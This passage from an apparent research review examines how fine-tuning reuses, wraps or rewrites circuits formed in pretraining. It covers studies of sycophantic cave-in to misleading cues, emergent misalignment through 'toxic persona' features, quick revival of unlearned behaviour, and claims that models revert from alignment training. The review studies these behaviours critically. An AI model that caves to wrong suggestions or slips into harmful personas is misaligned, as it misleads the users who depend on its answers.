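Simulations with four layers per pathway agreed with the equations. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B for the first 150 epochs, pathway A learned every feature. Blocking B from epoch 400 to 550 affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, and blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 had almost no effect.

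Pathway B could still learn. When the researchers permanently disabled one feature in pathway A, B learned exactly that feature once the block ended. The early advantage lasted because it left too little error to drive any change, as probably happened in Cheng and colleagues' damped model. This kind of permanence depends on the objective staying the same. If post-training penalises something a structure does, it creates new error, and the structure may start to change again.

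The two-pathway network ends up with the same input–output behaviour either way, so it can't explain why blurred pictures led to more mistakes. To study that, Kleinman and colleagues trained a deep linear network to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 known ones. The table was the sum of five patterns, each a list of row values multiplied by a list of column values. They had first trained the network on another table made of ten such patterns.

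If the switch came early, the network found the simple solution and filled the gaps well. After long training on the first table, it kept too many patterns, so it fitted the known entries but got the missing ones wrong. This error was larger in deeper networks. It disappeared when the first table had no more patterns than the second, or when the researchers supplied 3,000 or more known entries. The old solution therefore survived only where the new data were too sparse to rule it out. By analogy, a small fine-tuning dataset might leave a pretrained structure unchanged simply because the structure already fits the examples, even though a larger or more varied dataset would change it.

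### Learning a second language

People who start a second language after childhood usually learn it less well than people who start as children, and they rarely lose their first language completely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show the same pattern. They trained GPT-2 (137 million weights) and RoBERTa (125 million) on pairs of languages such as German and English, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models saw both languages from the start, while others began English only after six epochs of the first language.

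The models that started English late ended up at least as good at it as models that learned both languages together. When training on their first language stopped, they forgot almost all of it. Both results are the opposite of the human pattern. Extending training to 48 epochs per language did not entrench the first language either.

The human pattern appeared only when the researchers built it in. They used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language:

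L = L₂ + λR.

L₂ is the loss on the second language, R grows as the important weights move away from their old values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, models kept more of their first language and learned English less well. At least in these small models, learning one language did not by itself prevent them from learning another.

Speech models also give little support for a general critical period. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear sign of one, and models that started the second language later tended to do better at it. But Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found that speech recognition models kept traces of a first language after an abrupt switch to another, mainly in the lowest layers. These models relearned the first language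 14 per cent faster than models that had never been trained on it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that lacked the early training. A model that seems to have forgotten an ability may therefore keep part of what it needs to relearn it.

A single change of language might not be enough to reduce a network's plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding weights on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not part of the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

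All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle. The model with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens, and the largest improved by more than 1.5 per cent before it declined. The researchers reset the optimiser and warmed up the learning rate again for every language, so a learning rate that had fallen too low can't explain the decline. They also found a decline in models that saw the languages mixed throughout.

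This is direct evidence that long training can reduce plasticity in language models, but the loss was gradual and the models could still learn Vietnamese. Larger models could train for longer before the decline began, though doubling a model's size less than doubled that amount of training.

### Knowledge entropy

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not find a single cause for the decline. One candidate is that a model comes to rely on fewer of its neurons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this in OLMo 1B and 7B. Each neuron adds its own output vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers averaged the absolute activity *c*ᵢ of each neuron over 2,000 texts and calculated its share of the layer's total:

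*p*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ / Σₖ *c*ₖ.

The knowledge entropy of the layer has the same form as prompt entropy,

H = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. If all the neurons in a layer were equally active and half of them fell silent, its entropy would drop by log 2, or about 0.69. Because the averaging comes first, the measure describes how evenly a layer uses its neurons over many texts, and not how many of them respond to any one word.

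Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining in both models, in every layer and most in the last. To test whether the models also became worse at learning, Kim and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and trained them further on biomedical abstracts. They mixed in 130 paragraphs about invented but realistic entities, repeating each paragraph ten times. They then measured how much the probability of correct completions to statements about these entities had risen, and how far the model's scores on six general benchmarks had fallen.

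Later checkpoints improved less on the invented facts and lost more of their existing knowledge. Checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining tended to give the best final results on both measures, because the earliest ones learned easily but were still poor language models.

Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, since any two quantities that change steadily during pretraining will be strongly correlated. The intervention is more informative. In the final checkpoint, Kim and colleagues took the less active half of the neurons in each layer and multiplied the weights leading into each one by

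*u* = *q* × (average activity in the layer) / (the neuron's own activity).

With *q* = 1, a neuron with a tenth of the average activity gets incoming weights ten times as large. The altered model generally learned more and forgot less than the original when *q* was 1 or more, but learning and forgetting both got worse when *q* was 0.5.

The repair was only partial, and the altered model still did worse than mid-pretraining checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy. The same treatment tended to harm models from earlier stages. Relying on fewer neurons therefore seems to be one cause of poorer learning, but other changes during pretraining must also contribute.

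### Overtrained models are easier to damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make a fine-tuned model worse, even though it generally improves the base model. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on a test of instruction following, and 2 per cent worse on school science questions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, the 3-trillion-token model was about as good as one fine-tuned after 1.5 trillion tokens.

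OLMo-7B did not show the effect when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but it had only about a seventh as many tokens per weight as OLMo-1B. OLMo-1B's benchmark scores also fell only slightly, and the decline can't show which internal structures fine-tuning altered.

To find the mechanism, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They lowered the learning rate to zero in every run so that all runs ended at the same rate. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. The same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

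A linear network again shows how this can happen. It learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². But the feature also gives noise something new to disrupt. If the noise has variance γ² and the network's matrices are *d* by *d*, the noise does 2*d*γ²σ more damage than before. The net change in the loss after adding noise is

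2*d*γ²σ − σ² = (2*d*γ² − σ)σ.

Suppose 2*d*γ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 in damage, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01 but adds 0.05 in damage. Once only weak features are left to learn, more pretraining improves the undisturbed network but worsens the disturbed one.

An overtrained model can therefore still change substantially, because the same update to its weights has a larger effect on what it can do. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* describes such models as more plastic because they are more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. Kim and colleagues found that late checkpoints learned new facts less well, but both findings can hold because an update can disturb a heavily trained model a lot without producing much useful learning.

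How far fine-tuning changes a model also depends on the learning rate. For four models with a billion weights each, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* compared versions that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data at different learning rates. Those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had moved further from the base model's. The fine-tuning loss therefore doesn't measure how much of its pretrained structure a model has kept.

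How well a model can adapt doesn't depend only on the length of pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-1B while either shifting gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one or mixing in a fixed share of pretraining text. Both methods reduced the damage from overtraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay during pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning. In some cases, a base model that initially performed worse than another outperformed it after fine-tuning.

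### Fine-tuning from successive checkpoints

Fine-tuning can also reveal progress that a base model's scores don't show. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from across OLMo-1B's pretraining run of about 738,000 steps. The tasks fell into two groups. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking how a passage continues, the base model improved during pretraining, and fine-tuning added nothing at any checkpoint. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the base model never improved, but fine-tuning produced large gains at every checkpoint.

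On tasks like MNLI, later checkpoints also gave better results after fine-tuning, although the base model's score had stayed flat. The returns from further pretraining began to diminish at about step 424,000. Pretraining had evidently taught the model something useful for these tasks that did not show in its scores until it was fine-tuned.

The model could still learn such tasks from its last checkpoint, which is the important result for the early-intervention argument. Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model became less effective late in pretraining, but they used different fine-tuning data and learning rates, so there may be no single point after which this happens. Learning a new task could also make the model worse at others at any stage. After fine-tuning on a classification task, its scores on writing tasks such as summarising fell by 61 per cent on average.

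### How long networks remember their starting weights

If early influences generally persisted, the random starting weights, which are the earliest influence, should affect the finished network. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the overall size of these weights in image classifiers. They defined initialisation memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the starting sizes, so a value of zero means that the starting size no longer affects accuracy.

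| Training method | Initialisation memory (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 |
| Gradient descent with a standard, well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

With plain gradient descent, accuracy ranged from 59 to 85 per cent, even though every network classified more than 99.5 per cent of its training pictures correctly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the spread. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, removed most of it. The well-tuned recipe, which used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and random variations of the training pictures, eliminated the spread.

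Das and colleagues conclude that the number of training steps is a poor measure of how much a network has forgotten. They propose three other clocks, depending on what causes the forgetting:

- For the randomness of plain gradient descent, T = (1/*B*) Σ η².
- For weight decay, T = λ Σ η.
- For adaptive methods such as Adam, T = Σ η.

Here η is the learning rate at each step, *B* is the batch size, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The first clock scales with the square of the learning rate, as random drift does, and the other two scale with the learning rate itself. On this account, long training at a very low learning rate could preserve an early influence that shorter training at a higher rate would erase.

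Developers usually train language models with adaptive methods and weight decay, which tend to erase the influence of the starting weights. But Das and colleagues varied only the size of those weights, and the particular random values may have a weaker but lasting effect. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) followed a transformer through training on web text and found that its outputs stayed weakly correlated with the biases it had before training. The correlation was higher than for models that started from different random weights, and strong enough to help identify a model's starting weights.

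Such a trace may have little effect on what the model predicts. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did, so early differences may matter less in larger models.

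## What fine-tuning does to circuits that already exist

A network can be able to learn even if most of its existing structures stay the same. Fine-tuning only has to lower the loss on the new examples, which it can do by using an old circuit as it is, strengthening it, hiding its output or replacing it. The resulting models may behave identically, so researchers have to intervene on the internals or train the model further to tell which of these happened.

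| Outcome | What happens to the old circuit | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The same components do the same job in a new setting | The base model's circuit accounts for the fine-tuned model's behaviour, and putting the components' old weights back changes little |
| Strengthening | The same components do the same job with more effect | Copying their activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model improves the base model |
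| Wrapper | The circuit still runs, but a small learned change hides or redirects its output | A probe can still read the old result, and removing a few units or retraining briefly brings the behaviour back |
| Rewriting | The components compute something else, or new connections replace the old ones | The old circuit no longer explains the behaviour, and relearning takes as long as learning from scratch |

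Of these outcomes, only rewriting changes the existing structure itself. The outcomes can occur together, as when a model keeps a circuit and adds heads to it. No single observation is conclusive. A probe can detect information that the model no longer uses, and fast relearning may mean only that some useful parts survived, as in the speech models that had forgotten their first language.

### A counting ability under a wrapper

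In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models and artificial tasks because it is easier to see what fine-tuning does to an ability when researchers know exactly what the ability is. They built some models with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into transformer weights, and trained others on strings from a formal grammar, with tasks such as counting letters.

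In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters, mostly "a", during pretraining and was then fine-tuned to count "b". The researchers could add a shortcut to the fine-tuning data by using strings with exactly one more "b" than "a", which let the model answer correctly by counting "a" as before and adding one. They varied how many of the fine-tuning strings had the shortcut, and they varied the share of pretraining counting examples that involved counting "b" from 0.1 to 30 per cent. The fine-tuning learning rate was a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average.

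If the model had often counted "b" in pretraining, fine-tuning mostly amplified that ability. If "b" had been rare, the model relied on the shortcut, and its accuracy at counting "a" quickly collapsed. The model's internals suggested that fine-tuning had not deleted the ability to count "a", even though the model behaved as if it had.

Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose removal most improved the old task. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 of these neurons, which made up the wrapper, was enough for the model to count "a" well again, while its performance on "b" dropped. Linear probes could also still read the number of "a"s from the model's layers about as well as before fine-tuning. The probes got noticeably worse only when "b" had been rare and the model was fine-tuned at the higher learning rate.

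The researchers then retrained the models to count "a" and compared them with a model that had learned "b" in pretraining and had to learn "a" for the first time. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if "b" had been common in pretraining. If "b" had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps, while the comparison model took 4,500. The paper's summary understates the training needed by describing the revival as taking only a few gradient steps. In the rare-"b" case, where the wrapper is clearest, the old ability saved only a third of the training, so pruning and probing are better evidence for the wrapper than the speed of relearning.

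Revival was faster in a more realistic test with models that write short children's stories. The researchers used three protocols to fine-tune these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One protocol reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining.

| Steps of training on twists | Model that had unlearned twists | Model pretrained without twists |
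|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models started with the same behaviour but diverged within 30 steps. The figures are rough, though. They are all close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories.

The wrapper also depended on a low learning rate. In the compiled models, the attention heads still attended to "a" after fine-tuning on "b" at a low rate. At the higher rate, with no shortcut in the data, the attention pattern changed. So the old computation survived if it was still useful for the new task or if the learning rate was very low, and it could change otherwise.

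### Strengthened and bypassed circuits in language models

Two studies of ordinary language models also found that fine-tuning tends to keep existing circuits. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) identified 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. In three fine-tuned versions of the model, the same heads recovered 88 to 97 per cent of the accuracy. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the base model improved its performance, which indicates that fine-tuning had strengthened the existing circuit, although the two versions tuned on arithmetic had also added heads to it.

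*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) found that preference optimisation hardly changed the neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2. It shifted the activations that reach those neurons so that the neurons fired less, and the researchers could easily switch them back on.

That explanation was incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models before preference optimisation and set only the toxic neurons to their post-optimisation activity. This produced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the full reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity, and the others increased it. A bypass that leaves the old neurons intact can therefore be spread across the network rather than contained in a compact wrapper that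 someone could find and prune.

### The same heads behind four misleading cues

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) followed a more safety-relevant circuit through successive stages of post-training. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue could be a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a wrong earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example that gave the same question a wrong label. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it.

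Researchers often treat these as separate biases. To test whether they share a mechanism, Gupta and colleagues took prompts on which a cue had made a model switch its answer, and reset selected heads to the outputs they produced without the cue. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, resetting the same eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switched answers across the four cues, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8 per cent. In two models, heads chosen using three of the cues also reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the switches caused by the fourth, so the set was not just a collection of heads that each respond to one cue. In a model with 14 billion weights, however, the mechanism was spread across more heads, and resetting eight reversed only 44 per cent of the switches.

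Post-training clearly reduced caving (giving up a correct answer when a cue is added) in four of six base models tested in plain text, and seemed to increase it in one, OLMo-2. In plain text, a format both versions of Llama-3.1-8B can handle, the base model caved 75 per cent of the time and the assistant 58 per cent. In chat format, on questions that both versions answered correctly without a cue, the base model never caved and the assistant caved 48 per cent of the time. But the base model could hardly answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, so it had few correct answers to give up.

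Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six heads into Tulu-3-8B, an open assistant trained from the same Llama base. With the old weights, the assistant chose the cued option on 81 to 82 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 80 per cent before. Putting back the old weights should have removed cue-following if post-training had built it into these heads, so the result suggests that it had not.

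The null result is informative because copying other weights had a large effect. Copying the assistant's first 12 layers into the base model raised the share from 21 to 90 per cent, and copying only the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers raised it to 57 per cent. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the input to these heads more than what the heads do with it. The experiment with the null result copied only some of the heads' weights, so other changes within them remain possible.

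Activating the heads took very little training. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to weight matrices that otherwise stay fixed. In chat format, the resulting models chose the cued option on 86 to 94 per cent of the prompts. The full supervised version of Tulu, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80 per cent. Resetting eight heads that the researchers had found in another assistant undid 54 to 73 per cent of the new models' switches.

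These percentages are high partly because the prompts were ones on which that other assistant had given in. But on unselected prompts too, the cue had as much effect after 200 examples as in the fully trained model. Fifty steps of training on text without cues are unlikely to have built a new circuit for following them. Even without fine-tuning, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's share from 22 to 69 per cent. A developer could therefore cause this behaviour just by teaching a model to chat.

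### What reinforcement learning changed in the circuit

The last training stage of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 is reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option in checkpoints from before and after this stage. The effect grew by 1 to 12 percentage points in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant. The exception was a model with 70 billion weights, which reinforcement learning had changed very little.

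To locate the change, the researchers swapped attention patterns, which record how much each head attends to each position. They ran one checkpoint while forcing six of its middle layers to use the patterns that the other checkpoint had produced on the same prompt. Everything else in the model stayed as it was. The share of the difference that the swap moves is

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_other − S_own),

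where S is the cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option. Suppose the effect is 0.30 before reinforcement learning and 0.36 after it. If the earlier checkpoint reaches 0.34 with the later one's attention patterns, M is 0.67. For suggested answers in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, M was between 0.61 and 0.73, whichever checkpoint received the other's patterns. The six layers lie just below the heads that attend most to the letter of the cued option, so reinforcement learning seems to have changed mainly how information about the cue reaches the circuit.

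Swapping random sets of six layers outside the circuit always moved less than 30 per cent of the difference, but this result came from a second round of controls. Gupta and colleagues had set pass-or-fail rules in advance for many of their tests and recorded them in a project log without external timestamps. They list 13 rules that the results failed. One rule required the middle layers to move more than twice as much as any control set. In Tulu, random sets that included layer 17, which contains the circuit's main head, moved 63 to 74 per cent. The researchers then excluded this layer from the controls. That is reasonable if the layer belongs to the circuit, but they tested the fix on the same questions that had revealed the problem.

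Another test scaled one checkpoint's attention to the cue until its heads attended to the cued letter about as much as the other checkpoint's did. To pass, all four results had to reach 0.6, but one reached only 0.51. Scaling attention only at the three heads that attend most to the cued letter did not move Tulu's behaviour towards the other checkpoint's at all. There is fairly good evidence that the change lies somewhere in the middle of the network, but these tests don't show which heads carry it.

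The circuit also explains much less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, resetting its heads reversed 16 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's switched answers and 7 per cent of Llama's, compared with 7 and 5 per cent for the best random sets of heads. When a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, resetting the circuit's heads reversed 75 per cent of Gemma's retractions and 44 per cent of Llama's, but Llama's result missed the preset threshold of 50 per cent. Some of these heads may only help a model choose among lettered options. The circuit also can't fully explain sycophancy if post-training mostly determines which questions make a model yield, as the study of its development found.

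### New circuits for tasks the base model does badly

Reuse is easiest to find when the base model already has something worth reusing. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, instead chose arithmetic tasks on which base models did badly, such as continuing number sequences or finding the least common multiple. They fine-tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights and took the most important 5 per cent of connections at each checkpoint as the circuit. They then calculated how fast the circuit changed:

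Δ = (1/*n*) Σₜ (elements that changed between checkpoints *t* and *t* + 1) / (elements in the initial circuit),

once for connections and once for components. In the three tasks they compared most closely, connections changed two to three times as fast as components. New components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little.

Fine-tuning can therefore connect existing heads and feed-forward blocks in new ways, not just strengthen existing circuits. The ratio of two or three is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, so connections tend to change faster than components. A base model that gets the sums wrong has no working arithmetic circuit to lose, so the study shows that late training can form new circuits, but not that it would dismantle an old one that worked.

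Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, also found new attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked mathematical solutions and mapped its circuit every 100 steps. Many heads joined the circuit, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most were still in it at the end. Disabling about ten of the new heads made scores on mathematics tests fall sharply, often to near zero.

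These heads may not be as new as they seem. Park and colleagues mapped each model's circuit on text in that model's own style, so a head could appear in the circuit because the text was different rather than because training changed the model. A collapse in mathematics scores after disabling heads also doesn't show that those heads are specific to reasoning. In a related model of the same size, disabling heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced every mathematics score to zero. In a 7-billion-weight model trained on a stronger model's solutions, disabling the supposed reasoning heads raised the score on one competition from 40 to 53 per cent.

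### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How a circuit changes also seems to depend on the kind of training. Park and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. Fewer heads joined the circuit than under supervised fine-tuning. Many joined and later dropped out, and their number rose and fell with the reward. The heads that remained overlapped little with those that supervised fine-tuning had added.

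In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) compared how much of an existing circuit survives supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions and searched for the attention heads behind its answers before and after training. In the highest-scoring runs, 59.0 per cent of the original circuit's heads remained in the circuit after two passes of supervised fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also preserved more of the model's other abilities, even though it moved the model's output probabilities further from their original values.

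The difference is suggestive, but the circuits are so large that much of the overlap could be chance. The original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads. In another comparison in the same study, the supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52 per cent of the original circuit's heads, while a random set of that size would include 46 per cent. The reinforcement learning model's circuit included 68 per cent, compared with 51 per cent by chance. The study also tested only one model, which had already been through post-training before the experiment.

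The study also doesn't cleanly compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model. If so, reinforcement learning restored some heads that supervised fine-tuning had removed from the circuit, and the earlier disruption was partly reversible.

Preserving circuits helps keep old abilities, but it may also keep circuits that a developer would rather lose. In Tulu and OLMo-2, reinforcement learning left the cue-following circuit in place and made cues more effective.

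### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Amplification of an existing structure may also explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or subtly harmful medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples don't contain most of this behaviour, so it must have another source.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced emergent misalignment to features that represent types of character. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. The feature that best steered the finished model towards misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. On this account, the model learns how such characters talk during pretraining,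 and harmful fine-tuning makes the assistant talk more like one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the account in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each model on good advice and another on subtly harmful advice about the same subjects. After training on the harmful advice, 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were more active in the harmful versions than in the good ones, while features for refusal and for being an assistant were less active.

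To test whether these features cause the behaviour, they added one feature's direction at a time to the activations of a well-behaved model. About a fifth of the 126 features they selected could produce misaligned answers, while randomly chosen features almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, one jailbreak feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, a higher rate than harmful fine-tuning produced in any model. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature associated with claims to be an assistant instead cut misalignment from 23 to 2 per cent.

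The main limit of this account is that Vetter and colleagues measured changes in an existing dictionary of features, so they could see old features become more or less active but would have missed any that fine-tuning created. Their starting models had also already been through ordinary post-training, so the features could have formed then. The GPT-4o study is better evidence that such features form in pretraining, because its autoencoder learned its features from the base model. Another limit is that the amount a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model, so the most amplified features may not be the ones that matter most.

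Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Fine-tuning on requests and responses that another model invented from the documents caused up to 10.4 per cent misalignment, with far less incoherence. Random documents used in the same way, with the same settings, led to 4.0 per cent. The villainous content therefore contributes to misalignment, but it seems to need to take the form of an assistant's answers. One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role.

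### Whether untouched structures are out of reach

Fine-tuning often leaves older structures in place, but this does not establish the third premise of the argument for early intervention, that later training cannot change them. A structure can survive because changing it would not have reduced the loss, as with the early solution in the two-pathway network. If the fine-tuning examples never involve a circuit, or the model already handles them well using it, the circuit's weights hardly move, even if they would be easy to change.

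In several of the cases above, fine-tuning did not penalise the model's existing behaviour. The 200 assistant examples contained no misleading cues, so none of them penalised the model for following one. In the counting experiment, a model that counted "a" and added one already had the right answer for every string with the shortcut. Instruction tuning changed the weights of the H-Neurons unusually little, but this doesn't show how they would respond to training aimed at them, so they may be another such case.

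Pinpoint tuning is a more direct test. The method, introduced in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), ranks attention heads by their effect on sycophantic answers, then trains only the highest-ranked ones and freezes the rest of the model, so any improvement must come from changes in those heads. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the method to 32 of a model's 576 heads. On one test, sycophancy fell from 24 to 3 per cent, and the accuracy of the model's first answers rose from 77 to 96 per cent. On another, sycophancy fell from 27 to 19 per cent, which could be chance. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), which used the method as a baseline, reports that the benefit starts to level off at around 32 heads.

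Late training can therefore change heads involved in sycophancy when the loss favours it, and this can change the behaviour a great deal. Reducing caving to wrong suggestions while keeping the benefit of correct ones may be harder. When Gupta and colleagues cut Gemma-2-2B's attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its normal strength, they removed 75 per cent of the caving that wrong suggestions had caused, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. The model needs a way to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, which weakening the circuit doesn't provide.

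It is also unclear whether pinpoint tuning removed the heads' old computation or only added a wrapper around it. Researchers could test this by training the model to be sycophantic again and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists. The test would need a control model that had never learned to follow cues, which may be hard to find because most base models already follow them.

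## How much of a finished model's behaviour pretraining fixes

Fine-tuning often leaves older structures in place, so further training might bring back the behaviour they supported. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it does, because a model learns from far more pretraining text than alignment data. They call this tendency to revert "elasticity". If it is strong, pretraining largely determines a model's long-run behaviour, and later safety training changes that behaviour only temporarily.

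### Training as data compression

The argument starts from the fact that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to encode text so that a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. This is the token's loss measured in bits, so as training lowers the loss, the program can compress the training data to a smaller size.

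Ji and colleagues replace the language model with a simplified compressor that stores the probability of every continuation up to some fixed length. If it learns from several datasets, its probabilities are averages weighted by size:

*p* = (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃),

where *n*₁ is the amount of pretraining data, *n*₂ the amount of alignment data, and *n*₃ the amount of data in a small later fine-tuning set, the disturbance. Their theorem concerns what happens to the compression of the first two datasets as the third one grows. The two changes are inversely proportional to the sizes of the datasets, up to a constant factor.

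Suppose there are a trillion tokens of pretraining text and a billion tokens of alignment data, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, and the constant is 1. If the disturbance changes the compression of the pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, it changes the compression of the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token. The total change is 100 million bits for each dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one.

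The theorem assumes that continuation probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few continuations are very common and most are rare, and that its parameters are the same for every dataset. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. Identical parameters seem unlikely when one dataset is web text and the other is a collection of refusals.

A bigger problem is that a weighted average ignores the order of training. If pretraining text follows a harmful request with a refusal 10 per cent of the time and alignment data always does, a model averaged over 1,000 parts pretraining text to 1 part alignment data would refuse 10.1 per cent of the time. A real assistant refuses far more often because it was trained on the alignment data last. The theorem therefore describes a model trained on everything at once, which could not revert to earlier behaviour.

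Even the direction of the effect is unclear. The paper's measure is a constant minus the compressed size, so it rises when compression improves, but the text treats a rise as a loss. In the theorem, the measure rises for both datasets, which taken literally means that the disturbance improves the fit to the alignment data. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

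Ji and colleagues first tested whether models resist alignment. They fine-tuned a base model on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained earlier checkpoints to imitate the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some margins were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

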